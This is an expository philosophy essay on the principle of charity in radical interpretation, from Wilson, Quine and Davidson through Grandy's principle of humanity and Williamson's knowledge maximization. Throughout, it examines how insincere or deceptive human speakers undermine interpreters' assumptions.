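# The principle of charity in interpreting an agent's beliefs, and its limits when the agent may be deceptive

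## What an interpreter has to assume

Under the principle of charity, an interpreter should, other things equal, take an agent to be largely rational and to have largely true beliefs. The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle in 1959, and two American philosophers, W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson, later built theories of translation and meaning around it. In everyday conversation, hearers also assume that a speaker says what it believes, which is called the presumption of sincerity. Usually both assumptions hold, and nobody needs to distinguish them. But an agent that sets out to mislead may reason well and know the facts, yet still say things it does not believe.

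### The circle of meaning and belief

Suppose a husky has got into a garden and a neighbour calls over the fence, "There's a wolf on your lawn." She may use the word "wolf" as everyone else does and have mistaken the dog for a wolf. Or she may recognise the animal as a dog and use "wolf" for any large grey dog. A hearer can't tell which from the sentence alone. Knowing either what she meant by the word or what she believed about the animal would let the hearer work out the other.

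The problem hardly arises with a real neighbour, because the hearer already speaks her language. Philosophers remove that help to see what else the hearer relies on. Davidson called this task radical interpretation, which means working out an agent's beliefs, desires and word meanings with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of its mind. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe how he tried to get started when working out beliefs and working out meanings each depend on the other. He began with the attitude of holding a sentence true, which an interpreter might detect before knowing what the sentence means. He then held belief steady by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about her surroundings, which lets the interpreter begin to work out what her words mean.

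Assuming that a speaker is right gives a silly result when applied to a single sentence. If the neighbour is right to call a husky a wolf, "wolf" must cover huskies. The assumption becomes useful only across many of her statements, where her uses of "dog", "husky" and "breed" constrain one another. Siantonas (2023), in a doctoral thesis on theories of interpretation, points out that interpreting "dog", "breed" and "species" together makes it easier to settle whether a speaker means all dogs or only the breeds she has mentioned. If the neighbour calls every other husky in the street a dog, the best overall reading is that she has made a mistake about this one.

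### Wilson's Caesar and Quine's linguist

Wilson's problem in *Substances without Substrata* was much smaller than Davidson's: how a name comes to stand for a particular individual. He imagined a man, Charles, who makes five assertions about "Caesar": that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar) and was married to Boudica. The interpreter understands the rest of Charles's vocabulary but knows no Roman history. In Wilson's deliberately extravagant picture, the interpreter therefore goes through every individual in the universe looking for a match.

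No one fits all five statements. Julius Caesar fits the first four, and the fifth is true of the husband of Boudica, the British queen who rebelled against Rome about a century after Caesar's death. Wilson's interpreter picks whoever "will make the largest possible number of Charles' statements true", and so takes "Caesar" to refer to Julius Caesar. Charles's fifth statement is then false, and it counts as an error about Caesar because the four true statements fix whom he is talking about.

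Siantonas points out that this example assumes a lot. The interpreter already understands "conquered Gaul", and the rule covers only names. Charles must also be reporting on the past, not joking or telling a story. This last condition involves sincerity, and without sincerity the rule can give the wrong result. Suppose Charles wants a pupil to fail a history exam, so he says that Caesar ruled the Iceni, married Boudica, made Nero his co-heir and conquered Gaul. Three of these four claims are true of Prasutagus, Boudica's actual husband, so under the rule "Caesar" would refer to him, although Charles means Julius Caesar throughout.

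Wilson's count doesn't require Charles to be rational either. Siantonas observes that, for all Wilson says, Charles might have memorised eight sentences about Caesar as a boy, half of them false, and then by luck forgotten most of the false ones, which would leave the total unchanged.

Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) cites Wilson in a footnote and applies the idea to a whole language. Quine imagined a linguist among a people whose language has no known relatives and no interpreters. The linguist watches which sentences people assent to and dissent from. A word counts as "not" if adding it to a short sentence turns assent into dissent and dissent into assent. A word counts as "and" if people accept the compound exactly when they accept each part. Quine thought that if the linguist's draft translation manual then has these people readily accepting sentences of the form "p and not p", the manual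 must be at fault, because the words it translates as "and" and "not" fail his tests. His general maxim was that assertions that look startlingly false probably reflect a hidden difference of language. English speakers apply this maxim to each other. When someone answers a question with "Yes and no", the listener assumes that the question had two senses and that the speaker means yes to one and no to the other.

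The maxim rests on the judgment that a speaker's "silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Siantonas compares this with David Hume's argument about miracles, in which a sensible person accepts the less unlikely of two unlikely things. A linguist is much more likely to make a slip than a whole people is to make the same elementary error in logic. The argument also applies to other gross errors, such as mistaking food for poison or night for day. It weakens as errors become more ordinary, and Quine allowed the linguist to attribute an odd belief where avoiding it would make the translation manual much more complicated.

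Quine's comparison, though, covers only two explanations for a startlingly false assertion, the speaker's silliness and the translator's blunder. The speaker may also not believe what he says. Suppose an informant consistently assents to whatever he thinks false and dissents from whatever he thinks true. His word for "not" passes Quine's test, because adding it still reverses his answer. But his word for "and" looks like "or", because he assents to an "and" sentence when he thinks at least one part is false, which is when he would assent to at least one part on its own. His word for "or" likewise looks like "and", so the linguist ends up with a manual that is free of contradictions but has the two words swapped.

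### Three assumptions

An interpreter who takes people at their word is therefore assuming three things:

- The agent is rational: its beliefs hang together, and it acts sensibly on them given what it wants.
- Its beliefs are mostly true.
- It says what it believes.

The principle of charity covers the first two assumptions, but writers often extend it to the third, that the speaker is sincere. *A New Approach to Charity*, a chapter on the interpretation of arguments, describes Wilson's rule as the assumption that others "aim to tell the truth", although Wilson counted true statements and did not consider the speaker's aims. Davidson's version doesn't concern sincerity either. It has two parts, which Lander University's *The Principle of Charity* describes as principles of coherence (the speaker's thought is logically consistent) and correspondence (the speaker responds to the same features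 of the world as the interpreter would).

Suppose the neighbour knows that the animal is a harmless husky, but calls out "wolf" to keep the owner indoors so that she can get her ladder back from the shed without a conversation. Her beliefs are true, her plan is reasonable, and she understands the word as the owner does, or the plan would fail. Only the third assumption, that she is sincere, is false. An owner who applies Quine's maxim to her sentence will conclude that she means something unusual by "wolf", and one who trusts the usual meaning will conclude that she cannot tell a husky from a wolf. Both conclusions are wrong, even though it would be correct to assume that she is rational and well informed.

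Those two assumptions can even help to expose her. A rational person who believed that a wolf was loose would not stroll across the lawn towards the shed. Seeing her do so gives the owner a reason to doubt that she believes what she said, but only if the owner assumes she is rational.

### Lying, misleading and being wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) examines the traditional definition of lying, which is saying something you believe is false to another person with the intention that they believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the comrade is somewhere else. Ibbieta has lied, even though the comrade turns out to be in the cemetery. The lie does not have to succeed either.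 A schoolgirl who believes she has homework but says she has none has lied even if nobody believes her.

Honest error is the reverse of Ibbieta's case. If George says and believes that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction when it has none, he is mistaken but has not lied. Pepp, in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think*, explains the difference as a conflict between thought and speech, which is present in Ibbieta and absent in George. An interpreter who only checked statements against the facts would miss that conflict and mark Ibbieta as reliable and George as suspect.

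Deception is broader than lying because it requires no false statement. It means intentionally causing, or trying to cause, someone to believe something the deceiver believes is false (the encyclopedia's traditional definition counts only attempts that succeed). In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Mary believes what she says, so even the presumption of sincerity, taken strictly, holds for her. She exploits a further expectation, central to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, that people answer questions cooperatively. People can also deceive without words, for example by packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief, or by wearing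 a wedding ring while single. An interpreter who stops trusting speech and watches conduct instead can therefore still be deceived.

There is also insincere speech that deceives nobody. People say things they do not believe when they joke or speak ironically, and a servant who announces that "Madam is not at home" may expect the visitor to understand that Madam does not want company. Philosophers disagree about how much of this speech counts as lying. *Lying and Deception* reports that several no longer think lying requires an intention to deceive. Their examples include the guilty witness who denies everything despite overwhelming evidence and expects no one to believe it. This dispute matters little to an interpreter, because a falsehood that everyone sees through leaves nobody with a false belief about the speaker's mind.

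A harder difficulty is deciding what counts as saying something one believes false. Pepp discusses a British professor whose hiring decisions show that, deep down, she believes British degrees are superior. She is unaware of this belief and, having looked at the evidence, judges foreign degrees just as good. Hoping to fend off funding cuts, she tells a newspaper that British universities are the best in the world. She seems to be lying, yet in one sense she believes what she says. Some philosophers would reply that if it is unclear what she believes, it is also unclear whether she lied. Pepp answers with the case of Sue, who sees her rival Tom at his desk and minutes later tells her boss that he has skipped work for the beach. That morning Sue had noticed a man on the bus with a bag of beach gear and decided that he was skipping work. The man was Tom, but she had not recognised him. So in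 a sense Sue believes, of Tom, what she told her boss, yet she is plainly lying. Sincerity is a match between speech and belief, so it is only as definite as the belief. If one interpreter went by the professor's conduct and another by her considered judgments, they could disagree about whether she was sincere without either having missed a fact.

### Charity as courtesy

Many people know the phrase "principle of charity" from critical thinking classes, where it means a rule of fair debate. According to Lander University's teaching page, readers should temporarily set aside their own beliefs, suppose that the new ideas are true, and try to understand a view in its strongest and most persuasive form before evaluating it. Both this use and the one in interpretation go back to Wilson's article. Ralph Johnson, writing on argument criticism, had found no use of the term earlier than a 1973 textbook,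 and Griffin pointed him to Wilson's article in *Charity Begins Much Earlier Than Supposed*. Jackman describes Wilson's principle as it was then as a semantic rule for finding what the names in a speaker's language refer to.

Charity as a courtesy in debate and charity as a method of interpretation can lead to different readings. If an essayist's argument has a gap, a generous reader can improve the debate by supplying the missing premise. But the repaired argument may misstate what the essayist thinks, since the premise may never have occurred to him. Deception also affects the two differently. A debater can put a lobbyist's case as strongly as possible while feeling sure that the lobbyist believes none of it, but someone trying to find out what the lobbyist believes has to consider whether he is sincere.

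Davidson came to regret the name "charity", which he called a misnomer in an interview with the philosopher Ernie Lepore. Elsewhere he preferred "rational accommodation". In his view, an interpreter has to see a speaker as broadly logical, and as living in a shared world, to understand the speaker at all, so kindness has nothing to do with it.

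## Charity as a condition of having beliefs

Quine based his maxim on a judgment about likelihood, but Davidson made a stronger claim. He held that a creature has to be largely rational to have beliefs at all, and that anyone who speaks a language must be largely right about their surroundings. If he was right, the principle of charity holds for every speaker, so an interpreter takes no risk in relying on it. Davidson came to this view by asking how someone could use a stranger's behaviour to build a theory of what the stranger's words mean.

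### From a rabbit to a theory of truth

The interpreter starts by finding out which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. At first, the useful sentences are those the speaker accepts at some times and not at others, as things around him change. People hold "two plus two is four" true whatever is going on around them, so the interpreter can't learn what it means by watching their surroundings.

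The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* works through an example that Davidson took over from Quine. A rabbit runs past, and a man who speaks an unknown language, K, calls out "Gavagai!" An interpreter who can tell that he holds this sentence true goes through three statements:

1. On Saturday at noon, this speaker of K holds "Gavagai!" true, and a rabbit is visible to him.
2. Any speaker of K holds "Gavagai!" true at a given time if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker then.
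3. "Gavagai!", spoken by a speaker of K at a given time, is true if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker then.

The interpreter generalizes from what she observed one Saturday to all speakers of K as a scientist would, by collecting more cases. This gives her a rule about when speakers take a sentence to be true, but they could be wrong about rabbits. To get a rule about when the sentence is true, she assumes that speakers of K can generally tell whether there is a rabbit in front of them.

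She can't work through a whole language like this, because a language has no longest sentence. But people learn a language in a finite time and can then understand sentences they have never heard. So she looks for a finite set of rules about words and how they combine, from which she can derive a truth condition for every sentence. Davidson took this approach from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to do it for formal languages. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, gives an example in French. "Jean" refers to John and "Marie" to Mary. A name followed by "aime" and another name is true if and only if the person named first loves the person named second. A sentence with "Ce n'est pas le cas que" added to the front is true if and only if the original sentence is not. Anyone with these four rules can work out when "Ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true.

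A statement of a sentence's truth conditions can be correct without giving the sentence's meaning. "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green, because both halves of that statement are true, but this doesn't explain what "snow is white" means. Davidson's first answer to this problem was that the rules for "Snow is white" must also cover sentences like "That is white", which people say while pointing at things. A theory on which "white" applied to green things would predict that speakers call grass white, and they don't.

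Critics soon challenged this answer by taking a rule such as "'dort' is true of someone if and only if that person is sleeping" and adding "and the earth moves". Since the earth always moves, the new rule makes the same correct predictions, but nobody who says that Jean is asleep is talking about the earth. Davidson responded by also requiring the theory to hold as a law, covering what speakers would say as well as what they do say, and to be the best overall fit with the sentences they hold true. Ludwig doubts that being a law is enough. He thinks it is clearer to state that the interpreter's goal is a theory that gives correct meanings, and then to ask whether she could ever reach such a theory from her evidence.

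Once the interpreter has a draft theory, she uses it to predict what speakers will say, and corrects it when they say something else. She can now begin to find people mistaken. If a man holds "Gavagai!" true one evening when only a brown stone is in view, it makes better sense of him to say that he mistook the stone for a rabbit than to rewrite her rule so that the word covers both rabbits and brown stones at dusk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the interpreter as repeatedly adjusting beliefs to meanings and meanings to beliefs until both are stable. She may withdraw any particular belief she has attributed to a speaker, but on Davidson's view she can never give up the principle of charity itself, because she relies on it every time she makes a correction.

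### Coherence and correspondence

The two parts of Davidson's principle, coherence and correspondence, rest on different arguments. The argument for coherence starts from what it is to have a belief or to act. Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* argues that someone who believes there is a gun in the desk drawer must also believe that guns fire bullets, that desks are solid, and that drawers open and have space inside them. Without these beliefs, it would be hard to say that the first belief was about a gun or a drawer. Actions depend on beliefs in a similar way. "He stepped on the brakes to stop the car" explains what a driver did only if he thought the brakes would stop the car.

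If someone's thoughts and actions gradually became less coherent, we would at first call the person muddled, and later start to wonder whether there was an agent with beliefs at all. There is no sharp line between the two, because "agent" is a vague word. The requirement of coherence also allows a good deal of irrationality. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and so keep paying a penny to swap each for the one she prefers, without end. We can recognise this as a failure of reason because she otherwise makes sense: she knows what a penny is, wants to have what she prefers, and understands what a swap is.

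None of this tells an interpreter what "Gavagai!" means. For that she needs the principle of correspondence, which Davidson put in three ways:

- Speakers largely agree with the interpreter, apart from ignorance and errors that she can explain.
- When a speaker holds a sentence true, it usually is true.
- A speaker's beliefs, particularly those that his surroundings prompt, are mostly true.

Ludwig argues that only the version about beliefs breaks the circle between belief and meaning. If the interpreter knew only that "Gavagai!" is usually true when people hold it true, the sentence could still be about almost anything, since many things are true whenever a rabbit runs past. If she knew only that the speaker shared most of her opinions, she could not tell which of their many shared opinions the shout expressed. The version about beliefs helps because it links what the speaker believes to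 what prompts him to believe it. If rabbits regularly prompt a certain belief in him, and beliefs of that kind are mostly true, then the belief is probably about rabbits, because a belief that a fox was there would be false nearly every time he had it.

Davidson often wrote of maximising agreement, a phrase the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls misleading. The interpreter asks what she would believe in the speaker's position, but she also uses what she knows of his history and psychology, and she credits him with beliefs she thinks are false if they make him easier to understand. This brings charity closer to the principle of humanity, under which she would expect understandable errors from the start.

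Whichever wording she adopts, the principle of correspondence is about what speakers believe or hold true, and it places no limit on how often they say things they don't believe.

### The argument from public language

Philosophers have traditionally thought that someone could reason perfectly and still be wrong about nearly everything. In Descartes's example, an evil demon feeds a thinker false experiences, and the thinker draws sensible conclusions from them. Coherence doesn't rule this out, since the demon's victim may be as coherent as anyone. Davidson did rule it out, at least for anyone who speaks a language. His argument runs roughly like this:

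1. Language is a means of communication, so what people mean must be something that others can find out from public evidence.
2. An interpreter who starts with nothing but that evidence could therefore come to understand any speaker correctly.
3. She could do so only if the speaker's beliefs about his surroundings were mostly true.
4. So the beliefs of any speaker about his surroundings are mostly true.

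The argument's second step needs a firm basis, and Ludwig explains why by comparing it to Hume's problem of induction. People who expect the future to be like the past assume that nature is uniform. They can't defend that assumption by pointing out that their expectations have been reliable, because this again uses the past as a guide to the future. Similarly, an interpreter can't justify charity solely by the success of her interpretations, since she used charity to reach them. Davidson therefore needed to know, before any interpreting began, that interpretation can succeed. He thought the nature of language guaranteed this, because "public availability is a constitutive aspect of language".

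Ludwig accepts that language has to be a means of communication but denies that this supports the second step. On his view, it is enough that people with mostly true beliefs could understand someone whose language could express much the same things as theirs and who believed similar things about the world. Davidson needs any possible speaker to be able to interpret any other, whatever the circumstances. People who share a planet, a kind of body and a set of interests could talk to each other well, in a language that was public in every way that mattered to them, even if a visitor with different senses could never work out what they meant.

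It's also doubtful that the public evidence is enough. Quine had argued that "gavagai" has no single correct translation, because whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its attached parts. Ludwig adds that any event has many causes, most of which we treat as background. An interpreter who consistently treated a different cause as the important one could arrive at a very different theory that fits the evidence equally well.

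Davidson was not troubled by this. He compared rival theories to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers to the same temperature without contradicting each other. Numbers have more structure than temperatures, so some choices in using them to measure temperature are arbitrary. Ludwig replies that the comparison works only if the interpreter's language is richer than the speaker's, as numbers are richer than temperatures. When two people from the same linguistic community interpret each other, neither language can be richer.

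Davidson later brought in a second person to narrow the choice of what a thought is about. He suggested that a speaker's thought is about the common cause of the speaker's response and that of someone the speaker is interacting with, much as a surveyor fixes a position by sighting it from two places. Ludwig doubts that this narrows the choice very far. When two people watch the news together, the common causes of their reactions include the picture on the screen, the signal from the station, the satellite and the distant events that were filmed.

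We usually understand each other, and Ludwig's explanation is that real interpreters know more than the one Davidson imagined. They know how their own minds work and that other people have similar bodies and live in similar places, so they can make good guesses about what someone in front of a rabbit is likely to notice. On this account, charity is a well-supported expectation about creatures like us, but it no longer follows that every possible speaker must be largely right. It seems to me that the publicity argument shows no more than this. An interpreter of people can still use charity much as before, but she should be less confident in it the less she has in common with the agent she is interpreting.

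### The omniscient interpreter

Davidson also argued for this conclusion by imagining an interpreter who knows everything. Like any other interpreter, she can make sense of a speaker only by finding that he agrees with her on most things. Since all her beliefs are true, most of his must be true as well.

Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, grants that the argument is valid but uses it to challenge its premise that nobody can interpret a speaker without sharing most of his beliefs. In Bennett's view, Davidson had repeatedly asserted this premise but never shown it. It looks less plausible when we imagine an interpreter who knows everything, because there is no obvious reason she couldn't understand someone who was wrong about most things. Bennett finds it intelligible that bad luck and a weak intellect could leave a creature mistaken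 even about simple matters. He agrees that an interpreter should attribute no errors at first, because she can't explain a speaker's errors until she knows something about his mind. But he regards this as the simplest of many ways to start a theory, and a useful starting assumption needn't be true of all believers.

Davidson also argued that a belief gets its subject matter from the beliefs around it, so a person needs many true beliefs about a thing before he can have a false one. Wilson's example fits this well, since Charles's four true statements make his false one a statement about Caesar. Bennett suspects that the argument assumes people can think about a particular thing only by description, as whatever has certain features, and he rejects that assumption. A child who points at a distant light and thinks it is a nearby aeroplane about to land may be wrong on every count and still be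 thinking about that light.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson first used the omniscient interpreter in "Thought and Talk" in 1975, came to regret doing so, and left it out of his later discussions. He then based his case against massive error on the claim that, in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever causes it.

### Mistakes in reasoning

Some psychologists have objected to the other half of charity, the assumption that people are largely rational. Their evidence includes the selection task, which Ludwig describes. An experimenter lays out four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The subject has to turn over as few cards as possible to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right choice is E and 4, since an even number on the back of the E or a vowel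 on the back of the 4 would break the rule. Nothing on the back of the 5 could break it. Many college students turn over the E and the 5 instead.

The main reply is that an experimenter can count this as an error only if she assumes that the students got a great deal right. She assumes that they understood the instructions, could tell a vowel from a consonant, wanted to do the task, and believed that turning over a card would show them what was on the back. Without these assumptions, she would have seen only a hand moving two cards, and would have no grounds for saying that a student had reasoned badly about the rule. Ludwig cites the philosopher Ernest Sosa's comparison with eyesight, that human vision can fall short of some higher standard without most of us seeing badly.

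The students may also have made a smaller mistake than it seems, or taken the rule to mean something else. If a card shark says, "If it has this mark on the back, it's an ace," we assume that all the aces have the mark, because otherwise the tip would be of little use. A student who read the experimenter's rule this way would have a good reason to turn over the 5. That wouldn't excuse ignoring the 4. Ludwig attributes that mistake to inattention and notes that students see it when someone explains it.

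Stephen Stich raised a related objection, using Christopher Cherniak's example of people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy inferences hard. The example seems to show that a thinker doesn't have to make any particular inferences. Ludwig answers that these people might still be coherent overall, but doubts that they are possible, because their complicated inferences would use the same concepts as ours, and we wouldn't credit someone with the concept "and" if they couldn't see that "p and q" implies "p".

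These replies are convincing against the claim that people are generally irrational, but they don't establish how much rationality an agent needs. And if a defender of charity explained away every error as a misunderstanding, no experiment could count against the principle. Ludwig takes a more moderate position. He holds that the experiments may well show that most people fall below some standard of reasoning, but that charity never required them to meet it.

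The experimenter also assumes that the students were trying. A student who turned over the 5 to spoil the results would not have made a reasoning error, and her choice would be poor evidence of how she thinks.

### Where insincerity enters

Davidson's interpreter makes the same kind of assumption at the beginning. Every step of the rabbit example followed from the statement that a man holds "Gavagai!" true. But the interpreter observes only a man shouting, and she has to infer that he believes what he shouts.

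Quine's linguist worked with assent, which he tested by putting a sentence to people as a question and watching their response. Eelink (2014), in *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic*, points out that assent can be insincere, while holding true cannot, since to hold a sentence true is to believe it is true. Holding true, which Davidson uses as evidence, is therefore better evidence than assent if the interpreter can get it. But she can observe assent easily, even when it is insincere, whereas she can't tell whether a speaker who nods holds the sentence true without first judging whether he is sincere.

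In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson gave two reasons for thinking that an interpreter can recognise, before she knows the language, that a speaker holds a sentence true. One was that holding true is a single attitude that people can take towards any sentence. To say what a dog believes when it barks up a tree, we would have to choose between "the cat is up there" and "my furry enemy is up there", and nothing in the dog's behaviour settles which is right. The interpreter can identify holding true without making such fine distinctions, because she doesn't have to say what the speaker believes. His other reason was that she can sometimes tell that a speaker "intends to express a truth" without knowing what that truth is. This is plausible in many ordinary cases. If a stranger on a railway platform shouts at a child near the edge, someone who doesn't know a word of the language can tell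 that the shout is in earnest.

Bennett finds neither reason adequate. He doubts that an interpreter who does not yet understand any of a speaker's sentences could tell whether the speaker believes one of them to be true, or merely plausible, probable or desirable. To know that the speaker has truth in mind, she would need to see how his attitude to the sentence fits in with what he values and pursues. Bennett also complains that the whole project rests on the complicated notion of intending to express a truth, which he says Davidson took for granted. Bennett would rather begin with what a creature wants and believes, as shown by its conduct, and work from there towards what its words mean.

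Eelink reports that Davidson later refined the evidence, starting from a speaker's preference that one sentence rather than another be true, and allowed for degrees of belief. This answers part of Bennett's complaint, since the theory now includes probability and desire from the outset. It helps less with insincerity, because people can pretend to have preferences as well as beliefs.

Davidson wrote little about sincerity. Eelink finds that he assumed an interpreter could establish it before learning the language, and seldom discussed how. In "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974), he suggested that it might be possible to trace holding true back to plainer facts about behaviour, but this was not his main concern there. In "Thought and Talk", he described knowledge of what a speaker holds true as an intermediate stage, based on evidence from behaviour. He also proposed in that essay that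 to say Galileo believed that the Earth moves is to say that he would be honestly speaking his mind if he said something with that content. A liar's beliefs are then what he would say if he were honest, so the proposal doesn't help an interpreter who can't tell when he is being honest.

"Thought and Talk" also suggests that interpreters can get evidence from more than sincere assertions. When someone gives an order, we can infer that he thinks a related sentence false, because he wants the hearer to make it true. A person who says "Shut the door" presumably thinks the door isn't shut. A lie would be just as informative if the interpreter could recognise it as one, since she would then know that the speaker holds the sentence false.

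Eelink thinks this reasoning is circular. To draw the inference from an order, the interpreter has to recognise it as an order and know which statement goes with it, which requires some grasp of the grammar. But she was supposed to work out the grammar from patterns among the sentences that people hold true. Grammar is also an unreliable guide, because people use questions to make assertions, as in "Who cares?" Eelink thinks it more plausible that the interpreter begins with simple remarks like "Gavagai!" and works out the grammar as she goes.

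An interpreter can't rely on a word or a tone of voice to show that a speaker is sincere, and Davidson's account of language explains why. In "Thought and Talk" he held that once people understand a sentence, they can use it for almost any purpose, which would include misleading someone. In "Moods and Performances" (1979) he argued that no form of words could, by its conventional meaning alone, be restricted to a single use such as making an assertion. If a language had a special word for marking sincere statements, liars would use it too.

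How much lying harms Davidson's method depends on what the speaker is talking about. Davidson's interpreter begins with sentences about things she can see for herself, and speakers usually have little reason to lie about these. A man who wants to keep rabbits for himself gains nothing by denying that there is one in plain view, unless he wants to mislead her about what his words mean. So if she learns the word for "rabbit" from people who have no reason to do that, she may well get it right.

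The danger comes later, when she uses the dictionary to find out what people think about things she can't see. Suppose the man traps rabbits at a stream some miles off and tells her there are none there. Her theory gives the correct truth condition for his sentence, but if she takes him to hold it true, she will credit him with a false belief about a place he visits every day. Finding the warren would not require her to correct her theory of his language, even though she had been wrong about what he believed.

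## Expecting understandable error instead of agreement

If the trapper really believed there were no rabbits at the stream, he would be making a strange mistake, since he goes there every day. An interpreter who only counts a speaker's true and false beliefs will miss this, because strange and natural mistakes count the same. Several philosophers have therefore proposed that the interpreter should instead aim to make the speaker intelligible, by attributing the beliefs that someone with his evidence and upbringing would be likely to have, whether or not they are true.

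### The man with the martini

The best-known version of this view is the principle of humanity, which Richard Grandy set out in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). In his example, Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man is not a philosopher, but a philosopher is also drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wants to make as many of Paul's statements true as possible will decide that he is talking about the man in the garden, which makes his remark true by accident. Grandy thought this reading was plainly wrong, because Paul is talking about the man in front of him and has mistaken him for a philosopher.

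The interpreter can reach the better reading by imagining herself in Paul's place. She would have had no beliefs about a man she had never seen or heard of, but she might easily have misjudged a stranger who looked like a philosopher she knew. According to Siantonas, Grandy supported this with a causal theory of belief, on which Paul can't have beliefs about the man in the garden because he has no causal connection to that man.

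Grandy thought that the main purpose of translating people's words is to predict what they will do. We can't observe their beliefs and desires directly, but we can use the way our own fit together as a model. Siantonas gives the example of a bridegroom who wants to dance with his bride but thinks he will look clumsy. We know how most of us would settle that conflict, so we predict that he will dance. If we instead translated him as wanting to dance with an abacus and believing that this would halve Leeds United's shots on goal, we couldn't predict anything, not even whether he wants the team to win. Grandy considered a translation useless if it connected beliefs and desires in a way "too bizarre for us to make sense of". Whether the beliefs are true matters much less, since our prediction is just as good if the bridegroom is wrong about looking clumsy.

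The interpreter now has to ask how the agent could have come to hold each belief. Someone who grew up where wolves come into the villages in winter might well take a husky for a wolf at dusk. If a husky breeder makes the same mistake, it needs a special explanation, such as fog or lost glasses. Without one, the interpreter should reconsider what she means by "wolf" or whether she is sincere. True beliefs need an explanation too. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has objected that Davidson's principle would favour an interpretation on which Stone Age people accept many truths of quantum mechanics, if it happened to fit the structure of their language. The principle of humanity rules out this interpretation because Stone Age people had no way of acquiring those beliefs.

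The party example works best against an interpreter who simply counts truths. Davidson was already more careful than that in 1973, but he still relied on truth more heavily than Grandy did. In "Thought and Talk" he doubted whether anyone had ever really believed that the earth is flat, because people so wrong about the earth might not be thinking about the earth at all. Siantonas replies that this belief was not especially unreasonable before people had good evidence against it, such as reports that different stars are visible from distant places. Aristotle argued against several earlier thinkers by name for believing it, and it would be uncharitable to him to suppose that none of them did. I think Siantonas is right, because the ground looks flat and most of us would have thought it was.

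### Counting knowledge instead of truth

Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'Intuitions' and Scepticism about Judgement*, proposed another alternative to maximising true beliefs, which is to maximise the agent's knowledge. McGlynn (2012), in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*, describes the example Williamson used to motivate this. Emanuel wrongly thinks he can tell people's characters and life histories from their faces. He looks at a stranger, Celia, and forms many beliefs that he would express with "she", such as that she is a widow and that she grew up by the sea. All of them are false of Celia, but by coincidence they are all true of Elsie, whom Emanuel has never met or heard of. If the interpreter maximises true beliefs, "she" refers to Elsie, even though Emanuel is obviously thinking about Celia.

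The natural explanation is that Emanuel has a causal connection to Celia and none to Elsie. Williamson accepted this but asked which causal connections matter, and how to extend the account to things like numbers, which don't cause anything. He suggested that seeing Celia matters because it gives Emanuel knowledge. Emanuel knows that she is standing in front of him, whereas his beliefs would be lucky guesses if they were about Elsie. Interpreting his beliefs as being about Celia therefore credits him with more knowledge, even though more of them would be true if they were about Elsie.

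McGlynn accepts that an interpreter must respect causal connections, but denies that knowledge explains why. Suppose Emanuel is looking at Celia in a mirror without realising it is a mirror. His only belief about where she is, that she is standing in front of him, is false. He seems to have no knowledge about her that the interpreter could count, yet "she" still refers to Celia.

Counting what an agent knows can also give the wrong answer, as Al-Khalfa (2025) shows in *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge* with a case adapted from the philosopher Saul Kripke. A man meets Jones, a butcher, at the market. The next day he sees Smith in the distance raking leaves, takes him for Jones, and accepts the sentence "Jones is raking leaves." The name "Jones" still refers to Jones, so the sentence is false if Jones is at home asleep. But the man does know that the person he is watching is raking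 leaves, and his sentence would express that knowledge if "Jones" referred to Smith. Al-Khalfa lists eight sentences that the man accepts. Four of them express knowledge if "Jones" refers to Jones, and six do if it refers to Smith, so counting sentences wrongly favors Smith. Counting separate pieces of knowledge instead favors Jones by four to two, but the two tie when Al-Khalfa adds more of the man's observations to the list. An interpreter who counts true beliefs faces the same difficulties.

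An interpreter who follows Grandy avoids this problem because she doesn't count anything. She asks whom she would have had in mind in the man's place, and what she would have got wrong. Her method is therefore only as good as her ability to put herself in his place, while Williamson's interpreter could in principle do the counting for an agent quite unlike herself.

### Psychology in place of a principle

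Other critics thought that interpreters should rely on evidence about how people actually reason. The philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett made this case in *Rationality and Charity* (1983), where they distinguished five strengths of the principle:

1. Don't assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Don't give that interpretation any special favour in advance.
3. Don't judge people irrational without an account, supported by evidence, of what they are doing instead of reasoning correctly.
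4. Judge them irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never judge them irrational.

Thagard and Nisbett adopted the third version. They argued mainly that how well people reason is a question for research, and that anyone who held the fourth or fifth version would have trouble recognising the answer. In one experiment, subjects said that a hospital with 15 births a day was no more likely than one with 45 to have an unusual proportion of boys. The smaller hospital is more likely to, because small samples vary more. The third version allows a psychologist to call the subjects' answer an error because she can explain it. People without training in statistics fall back on more familiar kinds of reasoning that leave out chance.

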